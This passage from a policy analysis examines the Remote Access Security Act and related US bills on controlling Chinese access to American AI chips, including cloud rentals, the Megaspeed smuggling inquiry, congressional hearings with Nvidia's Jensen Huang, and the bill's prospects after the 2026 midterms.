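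Sales so far give this argument little support. By mid-January 2026, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had said that China was rejecting the H200, according to a note in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Nvidia received licenses in May but said they had attracted little interest. H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter. That could still be hundreds of millions of dollars, because the data center business was already bringing in more than $40 billion a quarter in mid-2025. But it is too little to keep China dependent on American chips or to take much of the market from Huawei.

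Rentals are better evidence of dependence. INF Tech rented Blackwell chips in Jakarta, and Moonshot planned to do the same, which suggests that Chinese developers still want Nvidia's best products even if they show little interest in the H200. The rentals also support the opposing argument, because they suggest that a lack of good chips still limits what these companies can do.

Opponents argue that the sales give China computing power that it can't yet produce enough of itself. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said in September that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". That is an exaggeration so far because sales have been low, though the licensing policy allows many more. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's chips will mostly add to China's computing power rather than replace Huawei's chips.

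The strongest support for the security case comes from BIS, which warned in its November rule that large amounts of advanced computing power could help hostile countries develop weapons of mass destruction, spy through cyberattacks and spread disinformation. H200s count toward the threshold in that rule, and the danger is the same whether the user owns the chips or rents them. Nvidia says the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips, but that doesn't rule out a civilian company training a model that the military later uses.

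White House spokesperson Kush Desai rejected the charge of weakness, telling Roll Call that the administration has "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". The November rule makes that claim easier to defend for rentals than it was in September, but the administration is less strict on direct sales of the H200 than it was at the start of 2025.

### The meetings with Xi and the administration's position on the bill

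Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026 and met him again in Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. After the second, Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). These announcements are about managing the risks of AI and don't settle which chips China may buy or whether its companies may rent chips in other countries.

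Despite the diplomacy, BIS released the November rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect three days later. But the diplomacy may have delayed other restrictions. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held off on restricting chip exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Lutnick's department was also not the main force behind the November rule, which BIS said was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The bill would give its new power to the Secretary of Commerce, and an administration worried about upsetting Beijing could leave that power unused.

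Neither BIS's announcement of the rule nor the Associated Press report, which also describes Lawler's bill, gives an administration position on the bill. Lawler said in April 2025 that he had worked with BIS on the language, which shows that the agency helped with the drafting but not that it endorsed the bill. The November rule shows that the administration accepts the bill's basic aim of bringing controls on remote access closer to those on shipments, but it is unclear whether Trump would sign the bill. The administration might welcome clearer authority or decide that its own rule has made the bill unnecessary.

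## Related bills and the Senate's handling of the measure to December 2026

Senators Dave McCormick (R-PA) and Ron Wyden (D-OR) introduced a companion to Lawler's bill, S. 3519, on December 17, 2025, almost four weeks before the House vote. Tom Cotton (R-AR) and Chris Coons (D-DE) joined them. The two bills share a name and a purpose, but the Senate version would give the Commerce Department much less power.

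### A narrower bill with the same name

S. 3519, as printed in the Congressional Record, would let BIS control remote access only to items on the Commerce Control List, and only by a "foreign person of concern". *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) lists the countries concerned as Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. "Foreign person of concern" covers their governments, people under their jurisdiction, and companies that are based there or have an ultimate parent there. The House text covers any foreign person and any item subject to US jurisdiction.

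The Senate bill also applies only to cloud infrastructure services, which rent out servers, processors and storage. The House text covers any network connection, so it could apply to a Chinese engineer who logs in to an American company's hosted chip-design program, while the Senate bill probably would not.

The biggest difference is the risk test. The House text covers a use that "could pose" a serious risk, while the Senate text requires that the use "has demonstrated" one. S. 3519 also restores the 2024 bill's examples of dangerous AI training and hacking, and adds surveillance designed to undermine human rights. Read strictly, the Senate test would make BIS wait for evidence of danger, which could come too late if a model helps someone build a weapon. A court might read the test less strictly, since a laboratory test can demonstrate a risk before any harm occurs. Even so, BIS would struggle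 to justify controls on a customer like INF Tech, whose stated business is finance and health.

S. 3519 might weaken BIS's current position. The November 2026 rule restricts large rentals to Chinese companies for almost any purpose. A data center operator challenging that rule could argue that Congress had specified when BIS may regulate remote access, and that BIS had not demonstrated a risk. BIS could answer that the rule relies on its separate power over transfers of chips. The House text would leave less room for this dispute, because the dangers BIS described in the rule would easily meet a "could pose" standard.

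The Senate version is harsher on cloud providers in one respect, though. The House definition covers only access that is at least negligent, but S. 3519 has no such limit. A provider that checked carefully and was still deceived by a shell company could therefore face a civil fine under the Senate bill.

Other parts of S. 3519 look like concessions to the cloud industry. The power to control remote access would end after ten years. Commerce would have to tell Congress how planned rules might affect American cloud companies' competitiveness. Within a year, it would also have to hold a public roundtable with industry and publish a report on matters such as compliance costs, privacy and licensing speed.

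In the House debate, Baumgartner seems to have described the Senate bill, S. 3519, instead of Lawler's. The country list and the concern with surveillance that he attributed to Lawler's bill are in S. 3519, and his example of a Chinese firm renting a chip cluster appears in nearly the same words in McCormick's press release. Any member who relied on his account voted for a broader bill than the one he described.

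### A year in the Banking Committee

The Senate sent both bills to the Banking Committee, where Lawler's first version had expired. As of June 2026, the Congressional Record showed no later action on H.R. 2683, and S. 3519 had not advanced either. There is no sign that the committee has voted on either bill since.

*Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), sent in February by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation with signatories from three other organizations, urged the Senate to act. It cited Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, which Barron's had reported had access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. That rental was more than six times the size of the one in Jakarta. The signatories acknowledged that it broke no export rule, because Tencent did not own the chips. If the arrangement is still running, the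 November rule gives the data center until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

The letter is less convincing on the military danger. It cites a Georgetown University analysis of thousands of AI-related contracts from China's military, which found that close to three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. That makes it plausible that a company renting American chips also works for the military, but it doesn't show that anyone trained a military model on rented chips.

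The signatories also treated the two bills as one, writing that McCormick and Wyden's legislation had passed the House. If the Senate approved H.R. 2683, the bill the House did pass, without changes, it would go straight to the President. But if the Senate approved McCormick and Wyden's S. 3519, the House would have to vote again, on a text that gives BIS less than the House wanted.

### Other bills on chips and cloud computing

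Several other bills deal with Chinese access to American AI chips, but most of them concern sales or smuggling.

| Bill | What it concerns | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreigners' use of American technology over a network | The Secretary of Commerce, by finding a serious risk; then BIS, by writing rules | The House passed H.R. 2683 in January 2026; the Senate Banking Committee has H.R. 2683 and S. 3519 |
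| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of AI chips to China and other countries of concern | Commerce, by certifying to Congress that sales meet set conditions | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026; senators put a version in their defense bill in July |
| Chip Security Act | Whether exported chips are where they should be | Commerce, by requiring a security mechanism for exported chips | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026; still under negotiation for the defense bill in mid-November |
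| GAIN AI Act | Priority for American buyers of AI chips | Chip sellers, by making chips available to Americans before exporting them to China | Passed the Senate in 2025 but did not become law |
| Cloud Security Act | Cloud providers' reports of suspected misuse | Nobody; providers may report if they wish | Introduced in the House in June 2026 |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would put part of the administration's chip policy into law. The House version would require licenses to export certain high-performance chips to countries of concern and would increase congressional oversight, according to the Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsors the Senate version. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes an 18-month extension of the ban on selling the most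 advanced chips to those countries. Before licensing exports of less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify that the exports would not reduce American supply or "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties".

That certification is the closest any of these sales bills comes to addressing remote access, but it is a condition on exporting chips. It would not give BIS power over the rental of chips already installed in a data center.

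Banks also sponsored the GAIN AI Act. His office says the administration adopted the act's main principles in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which does require exporters to show that their sales will not delay American orders.

The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the House committee's text, which would give Commerce up to a year to require a mechanism for detecting whether exported chips had been diverted. Commerce could choose remote location checks, "periodic" audits, or other methods. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that owners can move chips before an inspection they expect. In the Jakarta case, even a perfect location check would only have confirmed that Indosat's racks were in Jakarta, where they were allowed to be.

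Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced four more export-control bills in August. As IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) describes them, none would regulate remote access, but some would help with enforcement. One would double the time for bringing cases under ECRA to ten years. Another would let BIS hire up to 25 outside specialists. A third would make BIS review whether American affiliates of blacklisted foreign companies can get products their parents can't. That review might cover a company like Aivres, the California seller in the Jakarta deal, if Inspur's one-third stake in its parent makes it an affiliate.

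### The defense bill

The most promising route for any of these measures in 2026 was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defense bill, because Congress passes one every year. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts were set to go into the Senate's version, along with the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. Chow did not list the Remote Access Security Act among them. China's embassy objected to putting "negative content about China" in the legislation.

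*House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments* (E&E News) reports that the House Rules Committee allowed more than 300 amendments to the defense bill and blocked hundreds of others. It is unclear whether Lawler's June amendment got a vote. The House passed its defense bill in July (House Republicans, 2026), and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Rehman expected the final text in December.

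### Can a provider tell who is renting?

A license requirement for remote access works only if the provider knows its customer needs a license. A developer in Shenzhen can conceal its identity by using a reseller or a shell company, and S. 3519, like the House text, contains no know-your-customer rules.

This objection is much weaker for large rentals than for small ones. A company that rents 15,000 Blackwell chips has to negotiate a contract, make large payments for months and have its engineers work with the provider's. A provider that can't find out who is behind such a company probably hasn't tried very hard. An account that rents eight chips by credit card is easier to disguise, and a large provider may have many thousands of such accounts. Scattered small rentals are poorly suited to training a large model, which requires fast connections between chips, but they can run a finished one.

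A provider can check who owns a customer and count the chips it rents, but usually can't see what the customer is training. The House text suits that limit better because the Secretary could find that large-scale use by Chinese companies poses a risk, then write a rule based on who customers are and how many chips they rent. S. 3519 would require evidence that a use had proved risky, and providers would hold much of that evidence.

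The Cloud Security Act could help BIS get information about suspected misuse of cloud services. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) explains that current law generally bars cloud companies from giving customers' content or records to the government. The bill would let companies report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Moolenaar said in the same press release that the bill "will require" cloud companies to verify users' identities, but the release otherwise describes only voluntary reporting.

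A purely voluntary system is weak because a provider that reports a customer may lose the revenue. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would give providers a stronger reason to report, since ignoring warning signs could count as negligence. The two bills would therefore work better together. For a foreign provider such as Indosat, the threat of losing future chips would matter more than permission to report under American law. The Chip Security Act could support that threat by helping BIS find the large clusters whose customers it should ask about.

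### Megaspeed

In autumn 2026 a scandal over suspected smuggling, rather than remote access, revived congressional interest in chip controls. It concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that had bought Nvidia chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called BIS's November rule the first policy response to the scandal.

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that the company was routing Nvidia chips to China, according to Public Trust Tracker's web page *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement on November 17, 2026, that Justice was leading a criminal investigation. As of December 1, prosecutors had announced no charges, so the claim that Megaspeed routed chips to China remains an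 allegation.

Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, although Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and the government had not formally told Nvidia that it needed a license for those sales. Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records a month earlier (Gioino, 2026, *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China*).

On December 1, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang gave an 11-hour closed-door interview to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China. He said in his prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Meeks said afterward that Huang had conceded under oath that "some Nvidia chips" had been diverted there. Meeks's account did not name Megaspeed as the source, so it doesn't settle whether the company diverted chips. Committee Republicans said that Huang did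 not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling.

If Megaspeed did send controlled chips to China without a license, it broke existing rules, and Lawler's bill would add little. The bill would matter if a company like Megaspeed kept its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers. The smuggling allegations therefore support the Chip Security Act more than the Remote Access Security Act, although they have made Congress more interested in both smuggling and remote access.

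### The hearing on December 3

Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, said in his opening statement that companies and individuals were using smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and "remote access workarounds" to evade or violate export controls. He also cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and called this unacceptable.

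Scott's wording put lawful rentals in the same category as smuggling. He said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", but many of the rentals he described were legal. His committee had received two bills to close this gap in the law, and he mentioned neither in his opening statement. He promised a search for facts and demanded that Nvidia preserve its records.

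Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, focused her opening remarks on Nvidia's sales to China. She accused Huang of risking national security for profit and asked why the government had let him. Her complaint was about how the administration uses its existing powers, and giving it another power would not resolve that.

### What happens in January

Lawler lost his seat to Democrat Cait Conley on November 3, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Mike Lawler defeated in New York battleground district* (2026), so he will not be in the next Congress to press his bill. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not enacted by then expires. A new version of H.R. 2683 would need a new sponsor, a new committee vote and another House vote. The earlier 369–22 House vote would not carry over, though it would indicate support.

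Other House backers of the bill are also leaving. FDD Action lists Jasmine Crockett as the bill's Democratic co-lead and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois as an original cosponsor, and both gave up their House seats to run for the Senate in 2026. The Senate bill has more continuity because McCormick's term runs until 2031 and Wyden's until 2029.

Democrats won both chambers in November, as WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, so they will chair the committees. Meeks is in line to lead House Foreign Affairs. He negotiated the risk test in Lawler's bill, so he would have good reason to start from that text. After Huang's interview, however, he criticized the administration for not rejecting H200 license applications and not adopting new rules against smuggling. This suggests that rentals may not be his first priority.

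Elizabeth Warren is in line to lead the Senate Banking Committee. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the committee, called her "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" in November, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. He predicted that she and several Republicans would pursue chip export controls even if Trump pressed his party to drop them. Talking Points Memo reported that many Republicans were signaling support for a bill to tighten the controls, possibly with enough votes to override a veto.

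It is unclear whether such a bill would cover rentals. Cotton, a cosponsor of S. 3519, gave the best sign that it might when he said on November 24 that he had long warned the administration about China getting advanced chips "through both smuggling and remote access".
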